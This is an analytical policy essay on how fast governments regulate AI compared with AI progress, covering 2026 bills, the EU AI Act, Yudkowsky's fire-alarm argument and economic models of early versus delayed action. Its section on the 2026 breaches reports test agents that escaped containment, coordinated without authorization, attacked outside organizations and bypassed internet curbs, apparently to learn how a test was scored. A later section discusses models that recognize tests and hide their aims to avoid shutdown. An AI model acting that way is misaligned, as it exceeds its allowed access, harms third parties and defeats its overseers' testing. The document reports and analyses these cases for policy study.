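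Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that under this bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. By the end of November, Amodei wanted more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that his new outline for legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently.

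### Voters and the new Congress

Most Americans want more AI regulation than Congress has passed. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

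Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, many of those voters may have cared more about their electricity bills than about losing control of AI. Voters also approved more than 40 state and local measures restricting data centres.

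*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new majorities at 259 or more seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

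Trump may not veto every bill. He has repeatedly dismissed binding safety rules, but his Force now demands incident reports, and some Republicans have sponsored bills. If he blocks the SAFE AI Act and a new president signs it in February 2029, most of it would take effect in August 2030, three years and eight months from now, compared with about two years from now if Congress passes it by mid-2027. Companies would need further time to comply in either case.

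Congress has its own sources of delay. AP found no clear agreement on which ideas should go into a final law, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees. But more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group that plans to assess AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond.

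### Testing institutes, Britain and China

Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month. By the following year, both had agreements to test some companies' models before release, long before either country had a national law on frontier models.

A government can lose this kind of capacity quickly too. The Trump administration renamed the US institute in June 2025 and has since renamed it again to include the word "superintelligence". It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the institute has had no permanent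 head since. Congress has never formally authorized the institute, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The June draft of the act would have authorized it and allowed it $100 million a year.

The British institute has more money but depends on the goodwill of foreign companies and their government. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, then dropped the request in October 2026, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but hasn't passed any.

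China has been the fastest to impose binding rules on AI companies. Its regulators published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and the final rules took effect that August. The regulators could issue them without a vote in the legislature. But the rules were mainly about what chatbots tell the public, including on politics, so they are better evidence of how fast China can regulate than of how fast it is dealing with catastrophic risks.

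The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. In September 2026, 28 months later, they announced further talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government has agreed to limit what its developers build.

### How far does AI move while governments act?

METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every four months more recently. The table shows how many doublings fit into several lags at each rate.

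| Measure | Months | Doublings, one every 7 months | Doublings, one every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to power to fine frontier developers | 63 | 9.0 | 15.8 |
| The same, from ChatGPT's release | 44 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| New York's law, from bill to taking effect | 22 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| SAFE AI Act, from passage to most measures | 18 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| California's law, from bill to taking effect | 12 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
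| China's 2023 rules, from draft to taking effect | 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| White House accord, from signing to auditors | 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

METR's measurements give a rough check on the European figure. When EU negotiators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, GPT-4 was still among the best models. By May 2026, three months before the Commission could fine anyone under the Act, METR had measured a model with a time horizon at least 270 times as long as GPT-4's, an increase of about eight doublings.

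The measures at the bottom of the table were adopted quickly but are weak. The binding measures that address catastrophic risk took a year or more, and the fastest of them, California's law, mostly requires companies to disclose information. No government in the table has gone from a proposal to an enforceable power to block a frontier model for safety reasons in less than about five years.

A law isn't necessarily out of date after eight doublings, however. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and that duty applies equally well to much more capable models. Specific numbers go out of date faster. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Few models had reached that figure when legislators chose it, and many exceed it now. The legislators let the Commission change the figure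 without a new law.

Europe's next response should therefore be much quicker than its first. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a company to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market, which is close to the power the American bills would create. The Commission still needs the staff to spot a dangerous model and the will to act against a powerful American company. It also has little power over a model that a developer uses only inside its own offices in California, where AI systems that build their successors would probably first appear.

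## Will there be a clear warning in time?

A government can use emergency powers only after it decides there is an emergency. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had been warning about the technology for over a decade, argued that no event would settle whether AGI was close, and predicted that people would go on disagreeing about it until somebody had built it.

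### The smoke-filled room

The essay draws on an experiment about how people react to possible danger. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then piped harmless smoke in through a vent and waited six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

| Who was in the room | Number of trials | Trials in which someone reported the smoke |
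|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Three students | 8 | 3 (38%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). But in five of the eight groups, no one did, even when the smoke grew thick enough to make them cough.

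Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. Each tried to seem calm while glancing at the others, who seemed calm for the same reason. In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows the others have heard it too.

Later research suggests that groups aren't always so passive. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the effect disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies, where having other people there could even make someone more likely to step in. According to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, bystanders intervened in just over 90% of the public fights and assaults that researchers studied on security footage from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. But a fight is unmistakable, and the danger from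 AI is more like the smoke, which the students could tell themselves was something else.

### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that even inventors misjudge how close an invention is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside those projects knew even less. Yudkowsky accepts that other people have said "fifty years" and been right, but he argues that an expert who can't see how to do something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

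Two hand-picked examples can't show how common this is, but it can happen even to perfect forecasters. Suppose a breakthrough has a 1 in 20 chance of coming each year. A perfect forecaster will say every year that the expected wait is 20 years, including the year just before the breakthrough.

AI progress is easier to follow than progress toward flight was. METR's time horizons have risen fairly steadily, despite their faults, and nobody had a comparable measurement for flight. Fermi's mistake also didn't stop the US government from acting. Roosevelt set up his committee on the atomic bomb the same year, while physicists still disagreed.

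Yudkowsky also suspects that many experts who call AGI distant haven't thought much about what will happen sooner. He once asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One suggested a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking any. The other suggested a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50 and 60%, and within months researchers had reported one of about 70%.

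Some experts had said they would be convinced that AGI was near when they could see how to build it with the tools they had, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI struck them as intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky objects that all of these signs would come too late to be useful. Many chatbot users have now experienced the third, but this hasn't produced agreement that AGI is near. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that AI has also mastered chess, Go and making art, which people had once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent. It adds that some people saw ChatGPT's release as a partial alarm, since much more work on AI safety followed.

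Yudkowsky suggests a thought experiment for people who feel too uncertain to act. They imagine giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and that everyone else gives the same figure and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, their hesitation wasn't mainly about the date. This is a good test for a researcher choosing what to work on, but it is less useful for a minister, who may hesitate because a needless restriction would be expensive.

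### Do fire alarms work like that?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which ran the largest survey of AI researchers, thinks Yudkowsky misunderstands fire alarms. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which the person sitting with actors stayed put even though a real fire alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left readily once a person in a vest told them to go. Grace thinks alarms mostly help by waking people up, giving them a reason they can give for leaving other than their own nervousness, and carrying the authority of a university or employer that expects them to leave.

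She agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger, but she thinks they still respond. Evidence builds up, a few people speak out early and put up with ridicule, and others then find it easier to join them. She says concern about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA grew this way, with no single moment when everybody agreed. Hiroshima was about as clear an alarm as any in history, yet Japan still hadn't surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

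The record since 2017 supports Grace's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky expected people to stay about as uncertain as they were until very near the end, but heads of AI companies, legislators and the public have become much more worried without any agreed signal. That doesn't make waiting safe. If concern takes ten years to build and AI becomes dangerous in five, governments will still act too late, and Grace herself says this gradual process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge.

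### Which events move governments?

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real. The history of other dangers suggests such events move governments most when people can see the harm, know its cause and have a remedy. The ozone hole met these conditions fairly well, but with lead poisoning from petrol, people had a remedy without being able to see the harm or knowing its cause.

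AI incidents are often visible but easy to explain away. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to see whether they would help plan terrorist attacks. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, all four refused at first, but within 12 hours each had given information that could help an attacker. OpenAI responded that the office had tested an older version of ChatGPT months earlier and that its newer models were safer.

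That may be true, but a company will nearly always be able to say it, because an official investigation takes months and companies replace their models in about the same time. Congress then has evidence about the old model but only the company's word about the new one. The tests did lead Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator who had asked for them, to plan hearings in the new Congress.

Governments might take serious action on AI without a disaster, though many people assume it will take one on the scale of Chernobyl, and some even hope for one. Politicians could wait for proof of most past dangers because those dangers didn't threaten them personally. But an AI system that escaped human control might take away their power or kill them. If politicians believed this, they would prepare for it as states prepare for a possible war, without waiting to be attacked. Governments understood the importance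 of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

But leaders who take a technology seriously may rush to build it, as the United States did with nuclear weapons. Leaders who see AI as a source of power could likewise race to get ahead of their rivals. They would have a selfish reason for restraint only if they thought their own country's AI might escape their control. That idea is harder to accept than the idea that an enemy might use AI against them.

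### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without authorization, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

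Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three other organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The cases dated back to April, so outsiders first heard of the earliest at least three months later, and governments can't act on a warning until they know about it.

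These events are like the smoke in Yudkowsky's story, because informed people can read them in opposite ways. A sceptic can say that OpenAI told its agents to hack things, contained them poorly and should have expected the result. Someone more worried can point out that hundreds of agents worked together on an attack nobody had asked for, just to learn about a test. Both descriptions are accurate. The breach was clear evidence that developers couldn't reliably contain their agents, but much weaker evidence that AI systems would try to take power from people.

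OpenAI changed its behaviour within weeks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks. But in September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company paused much more of its work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

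The Senate took longer to respond. About eight weeks after the breach, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI. According to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026), Hawley called the company's leadership decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence. Hawley was already a well-known critic of technology companies, but a few years earlier a Republican senator might have felt silly citing such warnings in a formal inquiry. Other lawmakers sent questions of their own, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes growing concern in Washington that AI could escape human control.

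Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI" on 30 September, 11 weeks after the breach. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, but senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. The day before the hearing, a campaign group had sued OpenAI in California, asking a court to bar its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI said the lawsuit had no merit but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

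President Trump's position changed less. His administration now demands incident reports, but AP describes him as hostile to anything that might hold back an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. He has encouraged companies to police themselves.

### Did the alarm work?

The strongest evidence that it did is that OpenAI interrupted its own training, even though this delayed it in a fierce competition. Senators of both parties also took up the issue within two months. By December, there were several bills before Congress that would let the government block or shut down dangerous models.

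The other reading is that the breach mostly produced statements and voluntary steps. Nearly five months later, Congress has passed no law in response, and the accord that Trump and the companies signed in September is unenforceable. Yudkowsky predicts this sort of failure. His "law of continued failure" holds that an institution careless enough to ignore a large, obvious problem won't become competent at the next warning. The second OpenAI incident fits that prediction quite well.

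But five months is too soon to conclude that Congress has failed. The US government took three years to issue guidelines on recombinant DNA, which was one of the quicker cases. The breach seems to have shortened the first part of the response lag, the time officials take to recognize a danger, but the remaining steps still depend on ordinary politics. Even this effect is hard to measure, because new models, the companies' own warnings and the midterm elections were also drawing attention to AI. The sponsors of one of the July bills had also started work before the breach.

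### Dangers that may give no usable warning

An AI system that can recognize a test may behave well until it is in real use. Suppose inspectors run 1,000 tests and see no bad behaviour. What they can conclude depends on whether the system recognized the tests, which they may not know. If it can't tell that it is being tested, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. If it recognizes 99% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other ten are informative, and the inspectors can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than 26% of the time.

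Inspectors may also find it harder to follow a model's reasoning. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of AI companies, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do. If that continues, a drop in incidents could mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that the models had become better at hiding it.

Abilities can also appear to jump even when the progress behind them is smooth. If a cyberattack has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that manages each step 70% of the time completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. A model that manages each step 95% of the time completes it about 60% of the time. Someone who counts only completed attacks will therefore think the model almost harmless until quite late. Testing the steps separately would reveal the danger earlier, but outsiders can't test a model they don't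 know exists, and the most capable models may spend months inside a company before release.

The worst case is harm that nobody can undo. If an AI system took control and kept it, the first event clear enough to convince everybody would be the takeover itself, and by then it would be too late for any government to prevent it.

### The case that failures will be visible

People who expect useful warnings reply that some system with bad aims should try something foolish and get caught before a more competent one succeeds, because many companies build AI, with different methods and different amounts of care. The breaches of 2026 fit this account, since people discovered them and the damage was limited.

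In many fields, small accidents also greatly outnumber large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI incidents become a fifth as common with each tenfold increase in cost. There would then be about 125 (5³) incidents costing at least $1 million for every one costing at least $1 billion. The chance that the first incident to cost at least $1 million would also cost at least $1 billion would be less than 1%.

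This is a good reason to expect warnings of misuse and careless deployment, because small incidents have the same causes as big ones. It's a much weaker reason to expect warnings about a system that hides its aims. Such a system would have an incentive to avoid small failures, since they would lead people to retrain it or shut it down. Earlier systems that hid their aims badly could still provide warnings, but those would help only if people didn't assume the problem was fixed once the incidents stopped.

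Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Engineers choose how much smoke should set one off, and institutions decide that everyone will leave when it sounds. They make these rules long before any fire, so nobody can accuse them of panicking. Governments could do the same for AI by deciding which test results or incidents would require a company to stop, and by rehearsing what officials would do next. The tests would have to include tests of separate skills and searches for hidden aims, because an alarm that responds only to visible damage would miss the dangers that give the least warning.

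## When does uncertainty favour acting early, and when waiting?

A government that can't count on a usable warning has to decide whether to act on weak evidence. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Removing lead from petrol, for example, meant changing refineries and engines too, because carmakers had designed engines that needed leaded fuel.

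*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks and how to reduce them comes slowly. As Wiggin summarizes it, governments can act on limited evidence and perhaps hold back innovation, or wait for enough evidence and perhaps intervene too late. Collingridge worried mostly that late action would be difficult. With dangerous AI it might also be useless, because the harm may already have happened.

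One response to uncertainty is the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is hard to disagree with, since it rules out only one reason for delay. Stronger versions would forbid a technology until its developers prove it safe. But a ban has risks too. Banning an AI system that would have found a new antibiotic would lead to deaths that the drug could have prevented, and nobody can prove in advance that a ban won't have such an effect. A government that applied the strong version to bans as well as technologies could therefore neither allow the system nor ban it.

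Winter and Bullock add in *Radical Optionality* that strict early rules may drive AI development to countries with less oversight. They also object that the principle gives little guidance about what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks the rules should address. This is a serious problem for AI regulation, because a legislator who accepts that AI might be catastrophic still doesn't know whether to restrict computing power, test finished models or guard them against theft.

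### Option value and two kinds of irreversibility

Economists have a more exact way to compare acting now with waiting. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice has an easily overlooked drawback, because people can't revise it when they learn more.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to dam a canyon. The dam would be worth $100 million. The untouched canyon is worth either $20 million or $160 million, with equal probability, and a study will show which within a year. Building now would gain $80 million in the first case and lose $60 million in the second, an average gain of $10 million. If the government waits for the study, it will build only in the first case, and its average gain is $40 million. The extra $30 million is *option value*, what the government gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more.

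Environmentalists like this result, but it can equally justify delaying environmental regulation. Suppose the same government is deciding whether to make power stations fit filters that cost $100 million. The filters will prevent either $180 million or $40 million of damage, again with equal chances. Requiring them therefore leads to a gain of $80 million or a loss of $60 million, as with the dam, so waiting is again worth an extra $30 million. Here the regulation is the irreversible step, because the power stations can't get their money back if the pollution turns out to be mild.

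The MIT economist Robert Pindyck considered both kinds of irreversibility in a 2000 paper. Lasting damage is a reason to regulate early, and sunk costs are a reason to wait. In the filter example, suppose the pollution, if harmful, does permanent damage during the year of waiting. Waiting is still better if that damage is less than $60 million, the amount the government would waste on unnecessary filters. If the damage is more than that, the government should require the filters now.

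Both kinds of irreversibility apply to AI. Nobody can bring back the victims of a pandemic or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and people may not be able to regain control of an AI system that has escaped it. If governments act too soon, companies can't recover what they spend on complying with a pointless rule, patients can't recover the years they waited for a drug that AI could have found sooner, and a country that gives up its lead in AI may not get it back. Laws are also hard to repeal, especially once the jobs of officials and consultants depend on them.

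But the burden of many AI measures is easier to end than the cost of filters. If a government decides after two years that its reporting rule is useless, it can drop the rule, and only two years of paperwork will have been wasted. A three-month pause in training delays a company's progress by three months, and the company can then carry on, although its rivals may have caught up. Catastrophe is permanent in a way that these burdens aren't, which favours acting early when the measure is easy to undo.

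Waiting has option value only if the government learns something in time to use it. If the study of the canyon took 50 years, the government would gain little by waiting. How long a government should wait before acting on AI therefore depends on its chance of getting a usable warning.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real (p = 0.1). If it is real and nobody acts, it does 100 units of harm (H = 100). Acting costs 1 unit (c = 1). Early action prevents a share e1 of the harm, and late action a share e2. If the danger is real, the government gets a usable warning with probability q.

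A government that acts early always pays the cost, and still suffers whatever harm it fails to prevent. Its expected loss is c + pH(1 − e1). A government that waits pays only if the danger is real and a usable warning comes, so its expected loss is pqc + pH(1 − q·e2). Early action is better when

c(1 − pq) < pH(e1 − q·e2)

The left side is what the government saves on average by waiting. The right side is the extra harm it prevents by acting early.

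The table shows the expected loss from a well-aimed early rule that prevents 60% of the harm, from a badly aimed one that prevents 40%, and from waiting, assuming late action prevents 60%.

| Chance of a usable warning (q) | Well-aimed early rule | Badly aimed early rule | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 7.00 | 10.00 |
| 25% | 5.00 | 7.00 | 8.53 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 7.00 | 7.05 |
| 75% | 5.00 | 7.00 | 5.58 |
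| 100% | 5.00 | 7.00 | 4.10 |

The well-aimed rule does better than waiting if the chance of a usable warning is below about 85%, but the badly aimed rule does better only if that chance is below about 51%. This illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, since people who write a rule early know less and are more likely to aim it badly.

The result also depends on what the measure costs. If acting costs 5 units, as a binding restriction might, even the well-aimed rule is better than waiting only when the chance of a usable warning is below 18%. If it costs a tenth of a unit, as research or a reporting rule might, the government should act early unless it is about 98% sure of a usable warning. At the original cost of 1 unit, even the well-aimed rule costs more than it saves if the chance that the danger is real is below about 1.7%, and the government then shouldn't act without a warning.

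### What fast progress does to the sums

Fast progress shortens the warning time and slow government lengthens the response lag, so both lower q.

Suppose the warning time is equally likely to be anything from zero to five years, and the government needs two years to respond. It will then respond in time in 60% of cases. If AI progress doubles in speed and halves every warning time, the longest warning is two and a half years, and the government responds in time in only 20% of cases. If progress keeps its old speed but the government needs three years, it responds in time in 40% of cases. If both happen, it never responds in time. A government could offset the faster progress by cutting its response time from two years to one, which would bring the chance back to 60%.

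In the worked example, at a 60% chance, the well-aimed early rule does better than waiting, but the badly aimed one does worse. At 40% or 20%, both early rules do better than waiting. This is the core of the argument that fast AI progress and slow governments make early action urgent.

But fast progress can also make early rules worse, because AI may soon be very different from the systems legislators had in mind. If a rule written today would prevent only 20% of the harm, it is better than waiting only when the chance of a usable warning is below 17%. Waiting is still slightly better even when that chance has fallen to 20%. Faster progress therefore makes a stronger case for measures that stay useful as AI changes than for detailed rules about current models.

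### What the example leaves out

The government in the example chooses once, but real legislatures can act early and correct themselves later. Suppose the government adopts the badly aimed rule and, if a warning comes, pays another unit to bring it up to the 60% standard. The rule now beats waiting if the chance of a usable warning is below 75%, compared with 51% when the government couldn't correct it. But a bad law can also reduce what late action can achieve, by using up the political will for a better one or giving its beneficiaries a reason to defend it.

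The example ignores the possibility that a government that waits will also respond to false alarms. Early rules usually cost something every year rather than once. The example also leaves out how others might react. Companies might move abroad, or a rival country might speed up, and the rule would then prevent less harm at home and perhaps increase it elsewhere.

The most important omission is that governments can spend money to improve their chances of getting a usable warning. If better testing and faster procedures raised that chance, q, from 40% to 70%, the expected loss from waiting would fall by about 1.8 units, more than the cost of the measure. This preparation would be worthwhile even if the government never adopted an early rule.

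Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building up the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. The reason to start now is that institutions take a long time to build. Their proposals include reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, channels for allies to share information, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, testing before release, and standards for guarding models against theft. They think optimists and pessimists about AI should both want this capacity, even if they disagree about how to use it.

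They also claim that these measures would barely burden AI companies and that taxpayers would bear the costs. That seems right for whistleblower protection, but it is too optimistic about compulsory testing, which can delay a release. A government that prepares and then waits also remains exposed to dangers that give no warning, such as an AI system that successfully hides its aims. For those dangers, it must still choose between acting on weak evidence and accepting the risk.

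### Do people learn about AI by waiting or by using it?

In the worked example, whether the warning comes doesn't depend on what people do in the meantime. Some economists who model AI regulation likewise assume that people learn how dangerous a technology is as time passes, while others assume that people have to use it to find out.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, take the first view. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. The disaster, if there is one, comes at a random time that doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched. So each year without a disaster is evidence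 that there won't be one.

The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology in the least risky sectors first, then add the others, slowly at first and then faster. In the model's numerical example, the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to show itself, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology makes output grow by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

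If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for adopting a faster-growing technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. Fast growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. When the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

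Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax that differs by sector could correct this, but the government would have to know a lot about each sector. A simpler policy is to let low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and keep it out of high-risk ones until people are more confident that it is safe.

Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and stress that the results depend on their assumptions, so the 40 or 60 years shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The disaster in their model also harms only the sectors that have adopted the technology, as when schools come to rely on a harmful teaching tool. The model therefore leaves out a pandemic made with the help of AI, which would kill people in countries that had hardly adopted it, and an AI system that escaped from the company developing it.

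Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses the term "lab learning" for the assumption that people can learn about a technology's harms without using it, and shows that this assumption matters a great deal. In his own model, people learn by using AI, so if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

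To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose AI brings benefits of $100 billion a year, with a 30% chance that it also does $350 billion of damage a year. The net result is an average loss of $5 billion a year, so a government that expected to learn nothing would not allow it. The table shows the average gain over two years, ignoring interest, if the government can learn from the first year.

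| First-year adoption | If the government can withdraw AI | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half the economy | Gain of about $30 billion | Gain of about $11 billion |
| Whole economy | Gain of $65 billion | Loss of $10 billion |

If the government can withdraw AI, full adoption is best. It loses $5 billion on average in the first year, but it reveals whether AI is harmful, and in the 70% of cases where it isn't, the second year brings $100 billion. If the government can't withdraw AI, full adoption is a mistake, but a large trial is still better than keeping AI out. Gans finds the same pattern more generally. When adoption is reversible, learning by doing is a reason to speed it up. When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists bolder.

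He gives good examples of why laboratory tests may not be enough. Drug regulators can rely on trials because a drug works in much the same way after the trial. But people change their behaviour in response to AI. A chatbot might discourage students at first and later give them better personal teaching, while a social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and do damage once millions of people use it.

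This argument applies only to harms that people can survive and learn from. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he says resemble problems that earlier technologies caused. But if the first clear sign of harm could be a pandemic, releasing the model more widely is a terrible way to learn whether it is dangerous.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides how far to scale up a technology over time and can't scale it back down. The company learns both from each increase and from the passage of time, and it may know more than the regulator. It tends to go too fast because it gains more than society if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad.

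They find that the best policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator raises or lowers as news comes in. It is best in the sense that it gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the company learns and whatever exactly it wants, since the regulator knows neither in advance. It works because the company's bias is always towards faster growth. If the company has good news, it will go as fast as the limit allows, which is the speed the regulator would have chosen with its own information. If it has bad news, it may go slower, and society benefits from the caution. Of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

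Slower growth also helps in their model by giving people time to develop defences and pass laws. Their result therefore gives some theoretical support to pacing, including the growth limits in the draft SAFE AI Act. But the regulator in their model can measure how far the technology has advanced, enforce the cap, and ignore foreign competitors. Measures such as METR's time horizon are probably too rough to base a legal limit on, and a limit that binds only one country's companies might just let another country's companies take the lead.

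These three papers disagree less than they seem to, because people learn about different dangers in different ways. Governments will probably find out how AI affects jobs or schools only by letting people use it. The breaches of 2026 came to light during tests, although the agents did reach other organizations' computers. Both approaches may fail with an AI system that hides its aims. Time alone reveals nothing if the system keeps behaving well, and wider use gives it more opportunities to act on them. Governments can learn about that danger only if researchers find better ways to look for it, so a delay is valuable to the extent that somebody uses it for research.

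### Can high stakes justify anything?

Winter and Bullock argue that if governments accept that AI might soon transform the world, "virtually anything they can do to even marginally improve the odds" is worth its cost. Arguments like this worry many people because they seem to justify almost any expense.

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical version in a 2009 paper about climate change. The paper deals with "fat tails", where very large disasters are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In the earlier example, there were 125 AI incidents costing a million dollars for every one costing a billion, so the large incident does eight times as much damage as the small ones combined. Each further tenfold increase in cost adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the total grows without end unless something limits how bad a disaster can be. Weitzman showed that under certain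 assumptions society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce such a risk.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result depends on special assumptions, including that people would give up nearly everything to avoid even a tiny chance of losing everything. People don't behave like that, since they accept a small risk of death whenever they cross a road. But Weitzman's paper is still a useful argument against cost estimates that consider only the most likely outcome, because less likely outcomes may account for most of the expected harm.

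Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for letting a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweigh everything else. Suppose somebody claims that a $1 billion project has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a thousand trillion future lives. On average it would save a million lives, at $1,000 each, but anybody can invent such a claim and make the number as large as they need. Somebody else can claim that the same project has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing those lives, by delaying a technology that would have saved humanity from something else. Nobody has evidence to show which probability is larger.

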